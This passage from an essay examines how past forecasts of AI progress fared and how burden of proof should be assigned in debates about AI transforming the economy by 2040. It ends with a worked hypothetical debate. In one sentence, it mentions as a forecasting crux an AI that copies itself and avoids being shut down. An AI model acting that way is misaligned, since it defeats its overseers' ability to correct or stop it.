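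Another forecast that sceptics often cite is weaker evidence, because the quotation may not be genuine. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting, in three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. A colleague who had spent a lot of time with the reporter said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that a robot could explore the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky's own writing is a better source for sceptics, since he predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

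The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date 16 years later, expecting the necessary machine around 1994, give or take ten years.

Muehlhauser thinks AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate how much there was. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The last group was right. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, narrow programs that imitated a specialist's decisions. One of them saved the company using it about $40 million a year. The collapse of that boom shouldn't count as a second failed prediction of human-level AI, because few experts were predicting it by then.

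The early optimists also had almost nothing to measure. In 1961 Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 computer with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. A phone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704. The record from those years is a good reason to distrust eminent people who give dates without data. It is a weaker reason to distrust forecasts that extend a measured trend, though these can also fail, for different reasons.

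### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict AI's scores on benchmarks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best model to get 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was about 50%. Steinhardt's own forecast for 2023 was much better, with the result falling near the middle of his range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that machine-learning researchers had also improved by the second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low.

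The largest test of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Only some of the experts specialised in AI, since the tournament also covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

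Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, describe the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after looking at other teams' forecasts. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations as well as accuracy. The two groups' forecasts converged little over the four months, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

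By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities participants had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
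| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes aren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this affected all four. If they count as a single surprise, the likelihood ratio in favour of trusting the experts on AI is about 3. If they were independent, dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' and multiplying the results would give a ratio of about 65.

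Even that result may overstate the experts' foresight, because people who expect every technology to advance quickly will be right about the ones that do. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts predicted that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

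Earlier AI failures may have helped mislead the superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes a participant, Peter McCluskey, who recalled that many of them suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

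### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on forecasts by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
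| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters' errors on benchmarks went in both directions, but they underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because they started from an outdated figure. Many of them used a range that topped out at a tripling of revenue. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

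Todd, who writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, scored a wider set of forecasts in October 2026. Todd had expected faster progress than most panelists, predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best AI score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% a year before that. Most forecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

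Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underrated how quickly a low score can rise when it keeps doubling. A rise from 10% to 20% is one doubling, just like a rise from 2% to 4%. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a similar point in 1963, writing that people extend straight lines into the future although technology tends to grow exponentially. But scores near 100% can't double, so expecting scores to double helps only while they are low.

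The least accurate forecasts were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because solving a test problem with a known answer seemed much easier than discovering something new. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was among the few who predicted such progress. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

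*AI 2027* has held up better than most forecasts, although many readers thought it extreme. Todd cites an estimate from its authors' organisation that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the roughly 17 months from its publication in April 2025 to September 2026 would have covered about 12 to 15 months of the scenario. The scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

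The people who wrote the story awarded that grade themselves, and it covers only the opening chapters. The dates for the story's main predictions, which begin with automated coding in early 2027, have not arrived yet. If "early 2027" means March, the same pace would put automated coding between May 2027 and January 2028. This estimate assumes that the hardest steps in the story will be no further behind schedule than the easy ones.

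### Predictions that came too early

Some forecasts have been too optimistic. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but self-driving cars spread far more slowly. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic over the past 18 months, though only slightly. A better estimate for anything they promised in six months would have been six to 18 months.

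Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was a different kind of mistake. He drew a conclusion about employment from a claim about what a machine could do, without allowing for the rest of a radiologist's job.

Some of the forecasts researchers made in 2016 were too early and others too late, but Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges them about right overall. AI could write simple sorting programs in 2021, five years before the predicted date. The researchers also expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2022, but none could. Software was sometimes late too. AI had not beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, possibly because few people were trying.

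*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no general tendency to predict progress too fast or too slow, based on the 69 of 111 questions whose answers were known by June 2023. The recent run of forecasts that were too slow therefore doesn't reflect a constant bias, and adding a fixed correction to every forecast would be a mistake.

### Ability and economic effect

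Forecasts of AI's economic effects have fared differently from forecasts of its abilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. They deserve little credit for this, because enthusiasts and sceptics made the same prediction.

Forecasts of AI sales and use were too low. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high, so enthusiasts may overestimate sales too.

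The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks its survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. That exception is a large one, because customers usually pay for tools only if they find them useful. But even if every revenue forecast had been correct, that would not test the forecast of explosive growth.

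### From next year's score to 2050

In August 2025 Todd expected AI to need more than five years to get close to a perfect score on FrontierMath. It took about 13 months, roughly a fifth of that time. Nothing justifies dividing the LEAP experts' wait for AGI by the same factor, which would move their date from 2050 to about 2031. FrontierMath has answers that a program can check, unlike most of the work AGI would have to do.

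These records suggest that how accurately people predict benchmark results is a poor guide to whether they are right about the long run. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about the risk of human extinction. Forecasts of extinction differ from forecasts of growth, but both depend on similar judgements about unprecedented events.

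Long-range forecasts can also be logically inconsistent. After the tournament, AI experts gave a 15% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070, but only a 5% chance by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The superforecasters made a smaller version of the same mistake, with 3.8% and 3%. In the 2070 question, such growth was labelled "transformative AI", which perhaps made it easier to imagine.

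In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at past forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score, few forecasters had said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with.

One of the tournament's questions, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists, will give a partial answer that year. Superforecasters put the probability at 1%, and the five AI experts who answered put it at 9%. If he has affirmed it, the result will favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1, so three more years without AGI would be little evidence of which group forecast better.

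### Choosing which forecasts to score

People remember bold predictions better than cautious ones. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contained no prediction of when human-level AI would come. The best-known collection of forecasts is also unrepresentative, because about 70% of its 65 forecasts come from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and a single series of interviews.

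Scoring forecasts early creates the opposite bias. Suppose forecasters give each of ten milestones an even chance of arriving by 2030, and five of them do. By 2026, perhaps two have arrived. Anyone who scores only those two will conclude that the forecasters expected them years too late, although their probabilities were right. People could score the Olympiad gold medal, for example, because AI reached it early. Forecasts that expect a milestone too soon take longer to prove wrong. A fairer method is to fix the list of questions in advance and count every milestone that forecasters expected by the scoring date, whether or not it has arrived.

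The scorers also have to agree on what happened. In a discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, one person counted translation as solved after a few quick tests of ChatGPT, and another disagreed. They also differed over the video game StarCraft, where an AI had beaten 99.8% of human players but not the champions.

Todd's list has similar limits. It covers 18 months of unusually fast progress and relies heavily on mathematics, programming and revenue. Only five of Todd's own forecasts were formal enough to score, and two missed, both on the slow side. A list of forecasts about robotaxis, laundry and radiology could instead make AI forecasters look reckless.

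## What each side of a debate should be asked to show

Past forecasts don't show whose predictions about 2040 to trust, so people on both sides have to give reasons for their views. They often begin by arguing about who has the burden of proof. Enthusiasts point to AI's rapid progress and ask sceptics why it would stop. Sceptics answer that anyone who predicts one of the largest economic changes in history has to prove it.

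### Presumption and the burden of proof

The philosopher Douglas Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, defined the burden of proof as the strength of argument that one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation*, describe a presumption as a status that a claim can have, which shifts the burden of proof in a discussion. In a criminal trial, for example, the court presumes that the defendant is innocent, so the prosecution has to prove guilt.

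The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately warned that the side without the burden of proof can throw away its advantage. He compared it to an army that could easily defend its fort but marches out and loses in the open field. A sceptic makes this mistake by claiming that robots will never do a plumber's job, when it would have been enough to ask for evidence that they soon will. Debaters fight over the burden of proof because whoever avoids it can win without showing anything.

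*Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs*, a later paper by Walton (2010), separates a global burden from a local one. The global burden is fixed at the start and decides who has won at the end. The local burden moves back and forth as people make arguments. If a proponent presents METR's trend in time horizons, the sceptic has to answer it or let it stand. If the sceptic answers that the trend will level off in 2028, that new claim needs its own support. So even a sceptic who starts with the presumption in their favour can't answer every argument by repeating that the burden is on the other side.

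Scholars disagree about how far these legal ideas apply outside a courtroom. *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation* (2010) argues that legal and everyday disputes share enough structure for the comparison to be useful. An important difference for debates about AI is that the law decides who has the burden of proof in court, while people arguing about AI have to agree on it themselves and rarely do.

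### Three rules for assigning the burden

The simplest rule is that whoever makes a claim has to support it. In an example Walton borrows, a man finds a purse on a crowded pavement and keeps it until the stranger who says it is hers can describe what is inside. But the rule doesn't settle a dispute in which both sides make claims. "Growth will stay near 3% until 2040" is as much a claim about the future as "growth will reach 30%". Only people who make no forecast and just find the other side's case unconvincing are excused. They may say that nobody has shown a transformation is coming, but if they say it won't come, they have to support that claim too.

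Another rule puts the burden of proof on whoever predicts a break with history. One of the sceptics in a 2023 forecasting project on AI risk later defended this rule, arguing that nobody has ever built AGI or supply chains automated enough to run without people. Anyone who expects this to change soon therefore needs a model or principle that explains why the future will differ from the past. The sceptic added that people worried about AI may rely on long theoretical arguments because the historical record is against them.

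A rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever predicts a break with past trends is hard to apply here, because the trends conflict. Growth in rich countries has been steady for over a century, but AI's measured abilities and sales have been rising fast for years, so a sceptic who expects them to stall is also predicting a break. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a forum post from May 2026, uses this reasoning to put the burden on people who think human-level AI is very far off, because AI revenue growth would have to slow dramatically for them to be right. But AI sales can't grow larger than the world economy, so at least one of the two trends must eventually break, and the rule doesn't help us work out which.

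History belongs in the prior probability. If a sceptic starts at 5% because economic transformations are rare, reaching an even chance takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, which is already a demanding standard. A sceptic who asks for even stronger evidence because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence has counted the rarity of transformations twice.

The fairest rule is that anyone who states a probability, high or low, should give reasons for it. A 1% forecast of transformation is a confident claim. Moving to it from 20% requires evidence that is about 25 times as likely if no transformation is coming as it is if one is. This rule rewards vagueness, because a debater can avoid giving reasons by refusing to give a number. The best response is to accept a range or ask which bets the debater would take. Someone who won't answer in either form has expressed doubt but hasn't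 made a forecast.

### "Will happen", "likely" and "likely enough to prepare for"

How strong the reasons have to be depends on what the speaker claims. Walton lists four standards of proof from the law:

- A scintilla of evidence is at least one argument in favour.
- A preponderance of the evidence means that the arguments in favour outweigh those against.
- Clear and convincing evidence outweighs the other side by a set margin.
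- Proof beyond reasonable doubt also requires that little weight remains on the other side.

These standards of proof compare the weight of arguments rather than probabilities, but they match everyday claims closely enough to be useful. "AI will transform the economy" is a claim of near certainty, so it needs something like proof beyond reasonable doubt. "AI is likely to transform the economy" needs only a preponderance of the evidence, or a probability above 50%. Even the estimates of researchers known for taking explosive growth seriously are too low to support "will". Davidson gave it a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives, and Besiroglu's figures came to 52%.

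"Likely enough to prepare for" is a claim about what to do, and it can be true at a low probability. Preparing is worthwhile when:

probability > cost of preparing / loss that preparing would prevent

A retraining scheme that costs $2 billion and would prevent $40 billion of losses in a transformation is worth paying for if the probability of that transformation is above 5%.

Walton treats such questions as deliberation, in which people look for the best course of action instead of trying to prove a claim. In deliberation, the burden of proof can depend on which mistake would be worse. After contaminated imports of the blood thinner heparin killed patients in America, a member of a congressional committee suggested that importers should have to prove a shipment safe, instead of regulators having to prove it unsafe. Given the same evidence, the two rules would lead to different decisions when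 nobody is sure whether a shipment is safe.

Caution can also do harm. Walton mentions critics who blame a cholera outbreak on fear of chlorinated water. A government that restricts AI or spends heavily to prepare for it also takes a risk, so calling a policy a precaution doesn't settle who has to prove what.

### Why argument has moved so few people

Even with good rules, a debate may change few minds. In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker replied that such events seem confrontational and not truth-seeking, and Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed. But friendlier and much longer exchanges have not led participants to agree either.

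The 2022 forecasting tournament rewarded people for predicting the other group's answers, which is easier for someone who understands its arguments. One question asked for the chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median superforecaster's answer fell from 5% to 2.5% during the tournament, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25%. Moving the median superforecaster to the median expert's 25% would have taken evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6 at the start of the tournament and 13 by the end.

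The experts' 25% may not be very firm, because AI experts gave 5% after the tournament. The two groups may not have been the same people, but a new questionnaire may have changed the experts' answers more than months of argument had.

Perhaps the participants needed more time on fewer questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, working in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. The two groups debated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse by 2100, not economic growth. Each participant spent 25 to 100 hours on the project (Asterisk says 20 to 80). They read background material, argued on a forum, and held regular video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

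The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts gave the public and political response to AI as the reason, not anything the sceptics had said. Each group could state the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The groups also agreed that powerful AI is likely, with both giving about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100.

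The participants and organisers also came up with about 250 possible cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether evaluators will find an AI that can copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants' figures implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap. Another informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect trust in peers to notice important new evidence than conformity.

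The organisers picked these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so a more typical group might have shifted its views further. Even so, the project makes it hard to believe that more discussion alone would resolve the disagreement.

In the Asterisk essay, the sceptic from the magazine's 2023 debate with Besiroglu attributes the disagreement to weak arguments on both sides and very different priors, which come from a lifetime of evidence that has almost nothing to do with AI. Two people with very different priors can both respond correctly to the same weak argument and still disagree widely.

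Calling an argument weak because it failed to persuade anyone is close to circular, as the essay admits. The essay's better evidence is the content of the arguments. For example, Jones and Tonetti's model produces growth above 20% under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so it gives people who doubt an assumption little reason to change their minds.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the disagreement to people's views of history. They say the two camps differ over whether intelligence needs a biological brain, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress speeds up over the long run. They also distinguish people who think AI will inevitably transform society from those who think it probably will, and argue that the first group has a much heavier burden of proof.

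The 2023 project supports part of this account. Its sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large animals on most continents after humans arrived. But Fisher and Severini understate how many disagreements evidence can settle. For example, it has settled the argument about whether a language model could ever produce new mathematics.

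Stronger evidence should eventually bring the two sides together if they disagree mainly because the evidence is weak. If their views of history matter more, they first have to say which part of the past they are reasoning from. Having each side state its priors at the start of a debate can test both explanations.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) defends a more recent, "responsible" kind of scepticism that disputes less than earlier kinds. It accepts AI's rapid progress and doesn't assume that brains do anything a machine couldn't, but it doubts that AI will automate its own development within a few years, quickly surpass people at almost everything, and transform the world soon after. One reason for doubt is that events on this scale are rare. Williams thinks no sceptical argument is conclusive, and that the strongest show at most that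 enthusiasts are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

A sceptic who accepts this can still oppose a forecast for 2040, but should then give a later date. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, for example, gives 2055 to 2060 as the median date for American growth above 5% a year according to Ege Erdil, who wrote the review of explosive growth with Besiroglu.

### Questions for each side

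A judge, or anyone listening, should ask the proponent for:

1. a definition of transformation, with a number and a date;
2. a probability;
3. evidence for each of the five claims in the chain, from mental work through to growth;
4. a cause for every trend the forecast extends, and a reason to expect the cause to last;
5. a result that would lower the probability, and by how much.

The sceptic should give:

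1. a probability for the same event;
2. the claim in the chain that is most likely to fail;
3. the obstacle that will make it fail, and why the obstacle will still be there on the date in question;
4. a result that would raise the probability, and by how much.

Anthropic's economic scenarios offer three possible thresholds for a transformed economy, with growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) points out that American growth reached about 5% in the late 1990s, when the spread of broadband internet added around one percentage point, so a single year at 5% wouldn't show that anything historic had happened. Sustained growth above 5% is a better threshold, and two researchers with very different expectations used it as a shared milestone in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. It would still be a modest reading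 of "transform", and a proponent who chooses it should not then describe a world growing at 30%.

Anyone who extrapolates a trend should be asked what causes it and why that cause will last. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and concluded that technological progress in general was accelerating. Fisher and Severini report that he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. But he had no reason to think that whatever drove the doubling would last another century.

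A sceptic who names a bottleneck should also explain why it will last, because people put a great deal of money and effort into removing bottlenecks. The Bennett School, for example, objects that most economic studies examine how far AI will raise productivity, and few examine what people will want the extra productivity for. This is a fair criticism of those studies, but a sceptic who uses it as a reason to expect slow growth until 2040 must also explain why people with more money wouldn't spend it on better housing, care or medicine.

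Each side should be asked to name in advance a result that would change its mind. This is the hardest request to meet. At a Stanford seminar in October 2025, Besiroglu asked what would change economists' minds. Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* reports two of his suggestions: a long run of growth below 2% despite major advances in AI, and AI that does complex office work cheaply in simulated workplaces. Slow growth would be a reason for Besiroglu to change his own mind, but it would hardly surprise the economists. In a survey he cited, leading growth economists expected about 2% a year for the next century, and most put the likely range at 1% to 4%. The office test could change economists' minds, but only about mental work.

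Some simple arithmetic shows whether an answer makes sense. A person's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later:

probability now = chance of the result × probability if it happens + chance of no result × probability if it doesn't

Suppose a proponent puts the chance of economic transformation at 60%, sees an even chance of capable household robots by 2032, and says their arrival would raise the forecast to 80%. To be consistent, the proponent must lower the forecast to 40% if the robots don't arrive by then. Saying that their absence would change nothing contradicts those figures.

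By the same rule, a sceptic whose forecast is 5% should expect at most a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise it to 50%. Sceptics can therefore doubt that they will change their minds without being stubborn, but they should still be able to describe an unlikely result that would persuade them.

### A debate about 2040

Imagine a debate on the motion "human-level AI and robots will transform the economy by 2040". Nadia, who supports it, says that AI has just helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, that its abilities are growing exponentially, and that machines will obviously be doing everything by 2040. Felix, who opposes it, says that people have promised this since the 1960s, that economic growth has stayed near 2% for a century, and that the burden of proof is on her.

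Both openings are weak, and neither speaker has said what "transform" means. Nadia has offered evidence about one kind of mental work but none about robots, costs or adoption. Felix has offered a reason for a low prior but has not explained why these particular machines would fail to change the economy.

The judge starts by settling what counts as a transformed economy. Nadia and Felix agree that it means world output growing by more than 15% in some year up to 2040, not counting a rebound from a slump. The judge then asks for a probability at each step, the last of which covers both adoption and growth.

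| Step | Nadia | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all office work at human cost by 2035 | 80% | 70% |
| If so, at least 10 million robots that can do most manual work at human cost are in use by 2035 | 60% | 50% |
| If both happen, growth passes 15% by 2040 | 60% | 5% |
| All three | 29% | 2% |

Nadia also sees a 10% chance of such growth if the machines don't both arrive in time, which brings her total to 34%. She had said the transformation will happen, but by her own figures it is less likely than not.

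The table also shows that Felix and Nadia disagree mainly about what happens after the machines arrive. If Felix accepted Nadia's figures for the machines, his total would rise only from about 2% to 3%, even allowing for other routes. If he accepted her figure for growth instead, his total would rise to about 22%. The economists and AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey disagreed mainly about the same thing.

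So the judge asks about that step. Nadia says the robots would build more robots and the factories to make them. Felix says the obstacle is that mines, power stations and factories take years to build, and five years is too short. Asked why robots wouldn't remove that obstacle, he says extra labour doesn't make permits or grid connections arrive sooner.

Much of the two sides' disagreement about the future of civilisation depends on how long it takes to open a factory. On the earlier estimates for robots that build robots, 10 million robots at the end of 2035 would become a billion by the middle of 2040 if each round of investment takes nine months to produce working robots, or by the end of 2042 if it takes two years.

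Nadia thinks that if both kinds of machine arrive by the end of 2035, there is a 75% chance that the number of these robots will grow at least 2.5-fold in 2036. Felix puts the chance at 10%. The next table shows how learning whether this happened would change their forecasts for economic growth.

| Chance of growth above 15% by 2040, if the machines arrive | Nadia | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 60% | 5% |
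| If robot numbers grow at least 2.5-fold in 2036 | 72% | 41% |
| If they don't | 24% | 1% |

The gap is 55 percentage points now and would shrink to 31 or 23, depending on the answer. This is a good crux because either answer brings the two sides closer. Real debaters should expect less convergence, since the cruxes in the 2023 project were forecast to narrow disagreement only a little.

They could also bet $50 each on the answer and cancel the bet if the machines don't arrive. If the bet goes ahead, Nadia expects to gain $25 on average and Felix expects to gain $40, so both should be willing. By their own figures, though, the bet is more likely than not to be cancelled. A bet on how long the next few large robot factories take to open would be less decisive, but they would learn the result within a few years.

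### If neither side makes its case

The motion says the transformation will happen, so Nadia has the global burden of proof, and she loses even if the judge accepts all her figures. Her loss doesn't mean Felix has shown that no transformation will happen by 2040. He gave a reason to expect delay, but not one strong enough to justify a figure as low as 5%.

A failure to prove something is sometimes evidence against it. In Walton's example, the FBI investigates whether a man is a spy and finds nothing. If the search was thorough enough to have exposed a spy, it is reasonable to conclude, at least provisionally, that he isn't one. Ordinary GDP growth in 2026 is not evidence against forecasts of economic transformation, because both sides expected it.

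A judge who hears two bad arguments should keep roughly the estimate they held before the debate, adjusted for anything they learned along the way, rather than settle on 50%. A judge of this debate might put the chance that both machines arrive by 2035 at 41%, between the two debaters' figures, and already think such machines would have a 20% chance of producing 15% growth by 2040. Multiplying the two gives about an 8% chance of that growth, ignoring other routes to it.

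Someone who has to act must also consider possibilities that haven't been proven. Walton describes a man who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. The man is right to handle it as if it were, even though he has no evidence that it is. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project took a similar view of extinction, saying "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". If the probability is 8%, the motion about 2040 fails, but the $2 billion retraining scheme is still worth paying for.
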